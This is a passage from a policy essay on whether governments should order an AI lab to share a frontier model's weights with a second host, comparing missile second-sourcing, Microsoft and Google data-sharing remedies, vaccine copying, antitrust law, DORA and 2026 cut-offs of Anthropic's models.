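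Analysts would find it harder to tell afterwards whether B had lowered M's price than they did with missiles. The price of a given level of AI ability tends to fall quickly as chips and serving software improve, and a rival's release can push it down overnight. With missiles, analysts at least had several years of earlier prices from which to draw a curve.

Greer and Liao, cited by Washington, found that competition saved money when missile makers had idle factories and lost money when they were using more than 80 percent of their capacity. An AI host whose chips are already busy likewise has little reason to offer a ministry a low price. An order to share M would then add a second supplier with the same price and no room for new customers.

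### What is cheap to copy and what is not

A company that receives a model's weights can copy them exactly in minutes, so an order to share weights avoids the delay the Tomahawk companies faced while learning to produce the missile. The remaining costs are mostly for chips, security approvals and staff who know how to run the model.

Chips are the largest of these. Suppose that M's customers keep 10,000 chips busy and that B gets the same 30 percent guarantee as the missile makers. B would then run M every day on 3,000 chips and would know how to do it well. If A failed, B would need another 7,000. A missile factory can add shifts over several months, but the hospital needs M within hours, so B would need to have those chips ready. Keeping them idle would cost about $123 million a year at $2 an hour for each chip. It would cost less to let B rent them out on the condition that it can take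 them back in an emergency, as long as the customers who lose them can wait.

A defense agency would also need B to have cleared staff and government-approved computers for secret work. Those approvals can take months, so B would have to obtain them before anything goes wrong. A leader-follower contract could then pay A's engineers to help B set up the serving software. The government could adapt the Tomahawk terms to reward A for doing this well, promising it a larger share of government spending on M if B is serving users properly by a set date and reducing its payments if B is not. This standard is easier to define for a model than for a missile, because an inspector can send the same requests to both companies and compare the answers, speed and cost.

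The inspector would compare two copies of one design. *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition* (Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes this usual arrangement from the rarer one in which two companies develop different designs for the same purpose. With copies, the hospital avoids new tests, but if M recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, it will do so at B as well, and a trick that gets past M's trained safeguards will probably work on both copies.

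A different lab's model would have different faults, just as General Electric's engine did not share the F100's stalls. The two models would not be fully independent, though, because labs train on much of the same text, and a model that learned from M's answers may repeat some of M's mistakes. Two suppliers can also depend on the same third company, as when both Tomahawk makers bought the radar seeker for the antiship version from Texas Instruments. Two labs may rent computers from the same cloud company or buy chips from the same factory, so a ministry should check for this before counting them as two sources.

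The hospital could keep its tests of a second model up to date by sending it some ordinary requests every day. The Air Force learned about both engines by flying them, and a fault was easier to deal with when it appeared in daily use than when it appeared after the other engine had failed.

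## Orders to share secrets: software, search data and vaccines

American missile makers taught their rivals because the Navy was their main customer. A lab that sells model M to thousands of private buyers would more likely have to be forced to share its secrets, which governments have seldom done. The European Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose how its server software communicates, and Google now faces orders in the United States and Europe to share search data. During the Covid pandemic no government forced the makers of mRNA vaccines to teach anyone, so a company in Cape Town tried to copy one without their help.

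### Microsoft's server protocols

Offices use servers to handle logins, shared files and printing. By the late 1990s most office computers ran Windows, so a rival's server was of little use unless it followed the Windows protocols, the rules by which machines exchange messages. Sun Microsystems asked Microsoft for this information in 1998, and complained to the European Commission when Microsoft refused. In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it 120 days to provide rivals with complete and accurate descriptions of the protocols on reasonable terms. Microsoft did not have to disclose its source code, the text of the programs.

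Sun had lost interest by then. Nine days after the decision, it settled with Microsoft for almost $2 billion. A lab could likewise pay companies to drop their requests for its weights, so a state should not let its case depend on one complainant.

Microsoft asked the EU court to suspend the order and lost in December 2004. It then delivered documents that the Commission judged unusable. Neil Barrett, the computer scientist who monitored compliance, reported that programmers could not build a working product from them. Microsoft offered to license the source code instead, but rivals needed a description of the rules, and reading the code would have exposed them to copyright claims. In July 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each day of delay since mid-December 2005.

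The two sides also disagreed over price. Microsoft first wanted 3.87 percent of a licensee's product revenue for the information and patents together, or 2.98 percent for the information alone. In May 2007 it cut its European rates to 0.7 and 0.5 percent. The court upheld the disclosure order that September, and five weeks later Microsoft agreed to charge a one-time fee of €10,000 for the information and 0.4 percent of revenue for an optional patent license. The Commission fined Microsoft another €899 million for its earlier prices, and the court reduced that fine to €860 million in 2012.

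In the Commission's view, Microsoft could charge for innovation in the protocols but not for the value of connecting to Windows, since that value came from Microsoft's dominance. It found that 166 of the 173 unpatented technologies were not innovative. Lab A could easily show that M is innovative, so the same reasoning would allow a much higher price. A regulator would still have to work out how much of M's price reflects its quality and how much reflects a hospital's cost of switching to another model.

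The best-known licensee was a foundation acting for Samba, a free program that lets other servers work with Windows computers. Samba's programmers had spent years working out the protocols by recording the messages that Windows machines sent each other. The foundation paid the €10,000 in December 2007. Samba 4, the first version that could replace the Windows server that manages an office's logins, came out in December 2012, almost nine years after the order. Microsoft had meanwhile published more than 30,000 pages of protocol documents for anyone to read.

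Microsoft had the same trouble in the United States, where a 2002 settlement also required it to license protocols. A judge extended parts of the settlement from 2007 to 2011, largely because the documentation was still not good enough.

### What Google must share in the United States

In August 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, partly through exclusive deals that paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 he decided not to make Google sell its Chrome browser (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, 2025). He ordered it to share data instead, to deprive it of what he called "the fruits of its statutory violation" (Courthouse News, *Federal judge largely sides with DOJ in finalizing remedy*, 2025).

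The terms took another three months to settle. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to give rivals a list of the web pages in its index, with each page's spam score and the dates Google first saw and last visited it. Google must also share the user data behind two ranking models, Glue and RankEmbed, at least twice during the six-year term. Rivals pay only the marginal cost, which is what it costs Google to supply one more copy.

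The duty to share user data does not cover trade secrets "such as algorithms, ranking signals, or post-trained LLMs". A post-trained LLM is a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, that has been trained further to turn it from a raw model into a finished product. Mehta therefore ordered Google to share data that rivals could use to build competing products, but not a finished model like M.

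AI companies can qualify for the data because the judgment counts makers of chatbots that answer general questions as competitors. A qualified competitor must present a plan to invest and compete in search or search advertising, meet data security standards, accept regular audits and pose no risk to national security. It must renew its certification every year. Google (2025) had argued for tighter eligibility and a ban on resale, warning that resale would harm users' privacy. Mehta banned resale but let the technical committee or the court permit exceptions.

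Google must also answer some of its rivals' searches, with the same speed and reliability that its other customers get. In the first year a rival may buy answers for at most 40 percent of its American queries. The cap then falls over five years, which pushes the rival to build its own search engine. A similar order for M would make A sell answers to B, which would resell them to hospitals. B could offer lower prices and better support, but its service would fail whenever A's did.

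A five-person technical committee oversees all of this at Google's expense. The federal government, a group of states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two by majority vote. Members may interview staff, inspect systems and study Google's source code. They must not have worked for Google or its competitors in the previous six months, unless the court makes an exception.

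Google wanted to see every confidential document from rivals that the committee considered in making a recommendation. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026), issued by Mehta in May, limited Google to information the committee had relied on, because rivals might otherwise withhold information. Some states wanted to hide rivals' business plans even from Google's outside lawyers, but Mehta let them see a plan when Google believes in good faith that it needs the plan to judge whether a rival should qualify. B would face the same problem if it had to show a supervisor where it planned to run M and what it would charge.

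Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that by October 2026 Google was telling Mehta that the enforcers' proposals went beyond his order. Both sides have also appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, while Google wants it to throw out the monopoly finding. Throwing out that finding would also remove the basis for the order to share search data. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly requested oral argument as soon as December 9.

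### The European order for search data

The Digital Markets Act sets duties in advance for very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, so European regulators did not have to prove that Google had broken the law. Under Article 6(11), a gatekeeper with a search engine must share anonymized search data with rival engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

Google offered a dataset in March 2024, the day before the duty took effect. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes a quarterly file of about 30 billion rows that was on average four and a half months old on delivery. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, and there was no meaningful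 uptake. The offer also excluded AI chatbots.

After two years of talks, the Commission wrote the terms itself. Its July 2026 decision lets AI chatbots with search functions apply for Google's search data. An applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years in the market or more than €50 million in investment. Google must deliver the data about as fast as it uses the data itself, but no sooner than seven days after a search. Each recipient can have access for up to five years. Recipients may use the data to improve their search services but not to train general-purpose AI models. They must pass an independent audit before they receive any data, another within six months and one every year after that.

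The Commission also replaced Google's privacy filter. Google must remove names, account numbers and other rare terms, and each remaining record must fit at least 1,000 users with the same location, language and type of device. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* notes that the draft had set this minimum at 50. The final version also makes recipients keep the data in a separate computing environment, so that they cannot match it against other records to identify people. A could similarly cite real safety risks as a reason to remove M's knowledge of biology or chemistry from B's copy, and a regulator would have to decide how much of this was necessary.

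Google may charge only what it costs to share the data, plus a limited return on the capital involved. Wolters Kluwer points out that a patent owner who earns royalties wants many licensees and is tempted to overcharge them, while Google would earn almost nothing from sharing and so gains more by delaying the data or making it less useful. The decision also gives rivals no access while the price is being settled. Wolters Kluwer also objects that Google must judge whether a risky foreign state controls an applicant, a task better suited to governments.

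Cost-based pricing is easier to defend for search data than for weights, because Google's existing business already pays to collect the data, whereas A's royalty has to help pay for training M. The Commission's formula allows an extra margin if Google can show that its own use of the data no longer covers the cost of collecting it, but caps that margin at the percentage that Google Search earns. If sharing M cost A $5 million, such a margin would add a few million dollars to the bill, which in the earlier example should cover $2 billion.

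Sharing is due to start in January 2027. Google appealed on September 29, warning of "irreversible harm" (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026), and asked the court to suspend the order, as The News International (2026) reported. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, had already said that sharing would "endanger national security" (AP, *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android*, 2026). A could make both arguments more convincingly about weights. Search data loses value as it ages, and a regulator can stop the next delivery, but B would have all of M from the first day.

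### Copying a vaccine without its maker

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend intellectual property rules for Covid vaccines and treatments. The United States backed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021. Drug companies replied that a lack of factories and expertise limited supply more than a lack of licences did. In June 2022 the members agreed on a much narrower measure. For five years, it made it easier for developing countries to license vaccine patents without the owner's consent, but it did not oblige anyone to share know-how.

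Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid patents during the pandemic, so the effort to copy its vaccine comes close to a natural experiment on what a patent license leaves out. In June 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced a training hub for mRNA vaccines in South Africa. It asked the established makers for help but did not get it. Afrigen, the Cape Town company at the center of the hub, worked from published information instead, and by February 2022 it had made small laboratory batches of a vaccine modeled on Moderna's.

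After making a laboratory batch, Afrigen still had to produce larger quantities consistently, develop quality tests and run clinical trials before its vaccine could be approved. The WHO expected approval in 2024 and thought the makers' help could save at least a year. The WHO was urging the companies to share, so its forecast is weak evidence about the exact delay. Demand for Covid vaccines had collapsed by the time a product could have been ready, and the hub turned to other diseases.

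Production started much faster when the vaccine's owner helped. BioNTech, which developed its vaccine with Pfizer, agreed in September 2020 to buy a factory in Marburg, Germany, and started making the vaccine there in February 2021. Marburg already had trained staff and suitable equipment, so the comparison overstates the effect of the owner's help. Still, the gap between five months and the forecast of about three years suggests that a lack of know-how delayed production more than a lack of patent rights.

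Cooperation between rivals could also go wrong. In March 2021 the US government arranged for Merck, whose own Covid vaccine had failed, to make Johnson & Johnson's, and used the Defense Production Act to help equip Merck's plants. In 2022 the two companies went to arbitration over the deal. Another partner, the South African company Aspen, won the right to sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under its own brand but received no orders for it. A second source of M could also get no orders if hospitals had no reason to buy from B before A failed.

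Afrigen's delay, like that of the American firms with the German chemical patents, is weak evidence of how soon B could run M, because the weights are the finished product. It is more useful for estimating how long B might need to train a successor.

### When antitrust law makes a company deal with rivals

No antitrust rule required Google to share search data before it broke the law. In the United States, even a monopolist can generally choose its customers. The Supreme Court explained why in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a case about a telephone company that served its rivals' customers badly. The Court reasoned that firms build valuable things partly because they can keep them, and that forced sharing weakens this incentive. It also said that forced sharing would turn judges into "central planners" who set prices and quantities, and would put rivals in regular contact, which makes it easier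 for them to fix prices.

The Court left a narrow exception, based on *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the joint ticket and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price. The Court took this as evidence that the company was willing to lose money in the short run to weaken a competitor. Verizon, by contrast, had never voluntarily sold rivals the services in question, which a regulator already supervised.

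The Google case avoids these limits because the court ordered the sharing as a remedy for illegal exclusive deals. An American court could similarly order A to share M if A had monopolized a market through, for example, contracts that barred hospital software makers from using other models. The court would still have to conclude that sharing M would repair the damage. In *Final Judgment*, Mehta refused to order Google to share its own finished models.

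European law imposes a duty to deal more readily. In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters in Ireland and Britain refused to let a publisher print a weekly guide to all their programs, although viewers wanted one and none existed. The EU's highest court upheld an order to license the listings. The court turned that ruling into a test in *IMS Health* (2004), a dispute over a map that divided Germany into 1,860 zones for reporting drug sales and had become the pharmaceutical industry's standard. A dominant firm must license its intellectual property if the license is indispensable for competing in another market and the refusal has no objective justification, would eliminate competition there and would block a new product that customers want.

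The 2007 Microsoft ruling relaxed the test in two ways. The Commission only had to show a risk to all *effective* competition, even if a few rivals survived in niches. It also did not have to identify a specific new product, only show that the refusal limited technical development.

The Android Auto ruling of February 2025 went further for platforms. Android Auto lets drivers use phone apps on a car's screen, and Google had refused to make it work with an app from the energy company Enel X that finds charging stations. The EU's highest court held that Google's refusal could be illegal even though the app did not depend on Android Auto, because the indispensability test does not apply when a company has built a platform for other companies to use. Google could still refuse if access would endanger security or be technically impossible. Otherwise it had to build the connection within a reasonable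 time, and could charge an appropriate fee.

### A lab with several close rivals

Suppose A has 30 percent of the market and three other labs sell models about as good as M. An American claim would fail at once because A has no monopoly. Courts usually look for a share of around two-thirds or more. Even with 80 percent, A would probably be safe if it had never given the weights to anyone. The case would look more like *Aspen Skiing* if A had profitably let B host M for two years, cut B off when B launched a competing model, and refused B's offer to pay the full price. A court might then restore the hosting arrangement, but it would have little reason to give B the weights as well.

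Hospitals might argue that the relevant market is M alone, because they have spent so much on software and tests for it. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the Supreme Court accepted that a company facing competition in copiers could still have monopoly power over parts for its own machines. Kodak had tightened its policy on parts after customers bought their machines. A hospital would have a better case if A had broken a promise to keep M open to several hosts than if the hospital had known from the start that only A would sell M.

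A would probably win in Europe too. EU law presumes dominance at a market share of 50 percent, and findings of dominance below 40 percent are rare. Even if A became dominant, B would have to show that it could not compete without M, which is difficult while other labs sell similar models. B's plan to run M unchanged would also be unlikely to meet the new-product condition, because it would duplicate what A already offers. A version B adapted for hospitals, in a language M handles poorly, might meet it.

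The Android Auto ruling is more useful to companies that build on M than to those that want to host it. A opens M's interface to outside software makers, much as Google opens Android Auto to apps. If A were dominant and refused to connect a hospital program, the program's maker could complain without proving that M was indispensable. The maker would get access to M through A, so the hospital would still depend on A. A does not build the weights for other companies to use, so a company that wanted them would probably have to meet the older, stricter test.

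These rules therefore leave out the situation in which a hospital most needs help, because antitrust law considers whether a company is easy to replace in the market as a whole, not whether a particular hospital could replace it by next week. A state that wants a second source to protect continuity would need a new law, perhaps modeled on the Digital Markets Act, which relies on a company's size and role rather than a finding of dominance. The Act as adopted in 2022 has no category for AI models. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) recommend the search measures as a template for other jurisdictions. A law for model weights would need a different price rule.

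### Supervising an order to share M

| Case | Start | Usable result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft protocols, EU | Order in March 2004 | Accepted terms in October 2007 | 3 years 7 months |
| Google search data, EU | Duty from March 2024 | Sharing due in January 2027 | 2 years 10 months |
| Google search data, US | Judgment in December 2025 | Measures still in dispute in October 2026 | At least 10 months |
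| Vaccine copy, South Africa | Hub announced in June 2021 | Approval expected in 2024 | About 3 years |

A model that sells for a year would be obsolete before any of the three-year processes ended. Much of the delay came from negotiating terms after the duty to share had begun. To avoid that delay with M, the state would have to settle the license, price formula and list of approved hosts before A released the model. The Commission does some of this for search data by requiring template licenses and test samples. B could also practice on one of A's older models, so that its engineers had solved the main problems before M arrived.

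Someone also has to check what A delivers. The 2007 Microsoft ruling struck down the part of the Commission's order that required a monitoring trustee, because the Commission had no power to delegate its investigative powers to an outsider or to make Microsoft pay for one. A law on model sharing would have to grant those powers explicitly. The American judgment against Google provides them, and its committee reports every three months for the first three years.

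The supervisor of a weights order would need access to A's servers as well as B's. Otherwise A could give B the official version of M and quietly serve a better one to its own customers. The order could adapt the European rule that Google must share data about as quickly as it uses the data itself, by requiring A to give B each update on the day A's customers get it. The supervisor would also have to audit B's security and need permission to act within hours when a hospital loses service.

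Finding such a supervisor may be difficult. The people who can tell whether A's serving instructions are complete mostly work for A or its rivals. The American rule bars people from joining the committee for six months after such a job, and from working for Google or its competitors for a year after leaving the committee. Few AI engineers would accept those terms without very high pay. A shorter ban would attract more candidates, but A would have to show its most valuable secrets to people who might soon work for B.

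## What substitutes for a frontier model exist now

An order to share M would be slow and hard to supervise, so it would be worth the effort only for customers who have no alternative. Many customers can already buy M from another host or switch to a rival lab's model or an open-weight model.

### The same model from another host

Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon copies a lab's model and serving software into accounts that Amazon runs and the lab cannot enter. When Microsoft began selling Claude in November 2025, Anthropic ran the model and Microsoft handled access and billing. If Anthropic's servers failed, a hospital that bought Claude from Amazon could therefore keep using it, but one that bought it from Microsoft could not. Amazon and Microsoft can each sell Claude only as long as their contracts with Anthropic last.

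Oracle announced in August 2025 that it would sell Google's Gemini models, but through a connection to Google's own cloud, so Oracle would not be a backup if Google's cloud failed. OpenAI has been making its products available on more clouds. Directions on Microsoft (2026) describes a February 2026 deal that made Amazon the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for managing teams of AI agents. Since April 2026, OpenAI has been free to sell all its products on any cloud.

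### Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has held a license much like the one a state might order for B, except that OpenAI agreed to it. Under the terms as of October 2025, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including the weights and the code for running and fine-tuning the models (Microsoft, 2025). It also had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, but only until 2030 or until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. Those research rights included models that OpenAI kept for internal use.

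Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms in April. Microsoft's license still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive (Microsoft 2026). The announcement covers models and products but does not mention the research methods. While the license was exclusive, it gave OpenAI's customers a second source but made a third harder to get. A state that licensed M to B alone could create the same problem.

Most of the money flows from the licensor, OpenAI, to the licensee, Microsoft. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap. heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* reports that OpenAI pays 20 percent of its revenue. Microsoft had financed OpenAI since 2019 and owns about 27 percent of it, so the terms don't show what royalty B should pay A. They also don't contradict Katz and Shapiro's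 finding that firms tend to keep major innovations to themselves, because OpenAI shared its best models when it needed money and computing power.

Microsoft has also become a rival. In October 2026 its AI chief told staff that the company had trained a model that outperforms OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power (Ehsan 2026, *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*). Access to OpenAI's methods may have helped, but Microsoft also had its own researchers and far more money than most licensees would have. Lab A would probably cite this case as a reason not to teach B.

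### How close the rival labs are

By November 18, the top three labs were within four points of each other on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, calculates from nine tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 61. The lead had changed hands twice in about three weeks. When the current version of the index launched on October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place a day later with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

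The ranking depends on the choice of tests. On the previous version of the index, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra at the end of September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks later, on the new version, Argon trailed Astra by seven points. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 came first on three of the nine tests, and five other models led the other six. The hospital therefore can't tell from the overall ranking which model would best replace M for checking prescriptions.

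The differences users notice are even smaller. On the Arena website, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the results, gives Gemini 4 Carbon 1526 points in mid-November and Claude Opus 5.5, in fourth place, 1507. A 19-point lead means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 53 percent of the time. The best Chinese model in the ranking was 39 points behind the leader, so voters would prefer the leader about 56 percent of the time.

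A close rival helps only if the hospital can buy it. At launch, Google offered Argon and Carbon only to selected users. The strongest model can also cost far more than the next best. Running one task from the index costs about $26.54 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $6.44 with Gemini 4 Neon, based on figures in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A hospital that uses M for routine letters could probably save money by switching to a cheaper model.

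### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

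Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch's Alexander Barry finds a wider gap for hacking skills. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably the better guide to the gap on a hospital's own tasks.

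The gap also depends on how hard the work is. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent on a test of scientific research tasks, against 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The best model with weights already public scored 13 percent. A research institute that uses M for such work would lose much of M's value by switching, while a ministry that sorts applications might not notice a difference. If the hospital chose M in the summer and is still content with it, an open-weight model that trails by three months may already be as good as M.

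Most of the strong open-weight models are Chinese. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key releases from January 2025 to August 2026, ending with Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss came from an American lab. American companies use the Chinese models widely. According to The Record, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples in November, and recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work.

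If Congress followed that advice, a veterans' hospital would have to rely on American open-weight models. The best of these is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1. Raschka puts it 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi. American labs also release weights irregularly, so a hospital cannot plan on a successor. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving labs the antitrust protection they want in order to cooperate on security. Labs that claimed it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

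Where the weights are public, the market already provides what a license to run and modify M would. The Manhattan Institute points out that competition among hosts also pushes the price toward the cost of computing. These benefits depend on developers continuing to publish their weights. Alibaba, for instance, publishes many of its Qwen models but sold Qwen3-Max only through its own service.

### What breaks when a customer switches

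Connecting to another model is often easy because many hosts accept requests in the same format, but getting the same results is harder. Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the spacing, capitalization and punctuation of instructions, and one model's accuracy moved by as much as 76 percentage points. Formats that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another, so instructions the hospital's staff refined for M may work badly with another model.

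Software can also fail when the new model's answers are just as good. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave GPT-4 the same 50 easy programming problems in March and June 2023. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version wrapped its code in extra formatting marks. Those were two versions of a single product, and updates still cause problems. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about code, because it left out key facts more often.

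Models also differ in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of admitting that it does not know, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. The rate was 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, although Astra is the stronger model overall. A pharmacist who switches from a model that usually admits ignorance to one that guesses more often could trust the new model too much.

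The hospital therefore has to repeat its tests. Suppose it uses M for 40 tasks and clinicians check 200 answers for each, at three minutes per answer. That takes 400 hours, or a full week for ten clinicians. If the hospital keeps a second model ready and each model changes three times a year, the checks take 2,400 hours a year. A second host of M would save most of this work, which is the best argument for ordering A to share M when rival models are equally good. If A has fine-tuned M on the hospital's records, the hospital would usually lose that version too, since A keeps the weights.

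European law already makes part of the move easier. Under the Data Act, cloud customers can generally switch providers within 30 days after a notice period of at most two months, and from January 2027 providers may not charge for the switch. The customer is entitled to its own data but not to the provider's trade secrets, so it would not take M with it when it left A. The deadlines are also far too long to help in an outage.

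### Whether anyone has room for the customers

If one lab, A, failed, its rivals might not have enough spare chips to serve its customers. Suppose four labs, including A, each serve a quarter of the market and keep 80 percent of their chips busy. The other three would have enough spare chips for only three quarters of A's customers. They could serve all of them if they normally kept no more than 75 percent of their chips busy. If A had 40 percent of the market, its rivals would have to leave 40 percent of their chips idle, which no company does voluntarily.

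Labs don't publish how busy their chips are, but they have little reason to keep many idle. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that it expected to be short of computing capacity until at least June 2026. On June 4, 2024, ChatGPT was down for several hours, and Anthropic's Claude and the search service Perplexity also had trouble that morning. TechCrunch suggested that users switching from ChatGPT had overloaded them, though the companies did not confirm it.

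Labs can free some capacity quickly. Several sell cheaper service to customers who will wait up to a day for answers, and they could postpone that work in an emergency. If A goes bankrupt or a government bans M, A's own chips also become available, and a cloud company could use them to run other models within days or weeks. This wouldn't help if a fire or power cut had stopped the chips. The hospital could reserve capacity with a second supplier, as a ministry might with B, but a small clinic might be served last.

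### What regulators require of banks

Financial regulators have dealt with dependence on technology suppliers for years. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Before a bank signs a contract for a service that supports a critical or important function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and weigh alternatives, such as using several suppliers. It must have a documented and sufficiently tested exit plan, and identify other suppliers or a way to do the work itself. The contract must require the supplier to keep serving the bank for an adequate transition period.

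These rules would cover a bank that used M to decide on loans, but probably not one that used it only to draft letters. A transition period would help if A wanted to drop the bank as a customer, but would do little if A were bankrupt or its government had forbidden the service. A bank that bought Claude from both Amazon and Google would lose access through both if Anthropic withdrew the model, so its exit plan should name a model from another developer.

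DORA places the duty on the buyer, much like the first order on the ladder. European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical, partly because customers would struggle to replace it. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors can inspect these companies and issue recommendations, but they cannot order one to license its product to a rival. In 2023, American bank regulators also advised banks to plan for the end of a supplier relationship, but their guidance is not legally binding.

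Hospitals could follow the same rules at a moderate cost. But an exit plan that names a substitute works only if the substitute has enough spare capacity. If every bank in Paris names the same second lab, the plans may all fail on the same day even if each one passed its test. A single bank cannot detect this problem, so a regulator would have to compare the plans.

### Which orders would add something

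| Order | What the market already supplies | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers must use several developers | Three labs with models of similar strength | Users who have tested only one model, or whose task only one can do |
| M must run at several hosts | Claude at Amazon and Google, and OpenAI's models at Microsoft and partly at Amazon | Users of Gemini, which Oracle only resells |
| A sealed copy sits in escrow | No publicly known arrangement at a frontier lab | Users of closed models with a single host |
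| B may run or modify M | Microsoft's license from OpenAI, and open-weight models for everyone | Users who need the best closed models from other labs |
| A must teach B | Microsoft's research rights under the 2025 terms | Other companies that want to build a frontier model |

For most everyday work, the hospital can get a good substitute now. Its main problem is that it has not tested one or reserved capacity for it. An order to A would solve only the lack of testing. A rule like DORA's would address both more cheaply if it also required proof of capacity.

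Existing substitutes are least useful to customers who need the newest model for difficult work. When no rival's model can do the job, an open-weight equivalent is months away, and a second host helps only if A has allowed one. Government agencies barred from using Chinese models wait longer for an open-weight equivalent, about six months by Raschka's measure. Customers who need the newest model would gain the most from an order to share M, but A's lead over its rivals may last only weeks, so B would have to run M almost from the day of its release to help them.

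## Cut-offs in 2026 and the American turn to several suppliers

In 2026 many users had to replace a frontier model they relied on. In the two main cases, the US government cut off access to models from the American lab Anthropic. Federal agencies began dropping Anthropic's Claude in late February, and export controls ended public access to the company's Fable and Mythos models in June. A week before the export controls, President Trump told the national security agencies to buy AI from several companies.

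### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, ran special versions called Claude Gov on other contractors' platforms. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms always barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had heard only praise from government customers about Claude's performance.

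In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording into every AI contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company serve without the limits, though the Act may not allow that. He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors.

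Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Those contractors include Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing power (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*). In early March Hegseth made the label formal, and the Pentagon's technology chief ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. The government had publicly used the laws behind the label only once before, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

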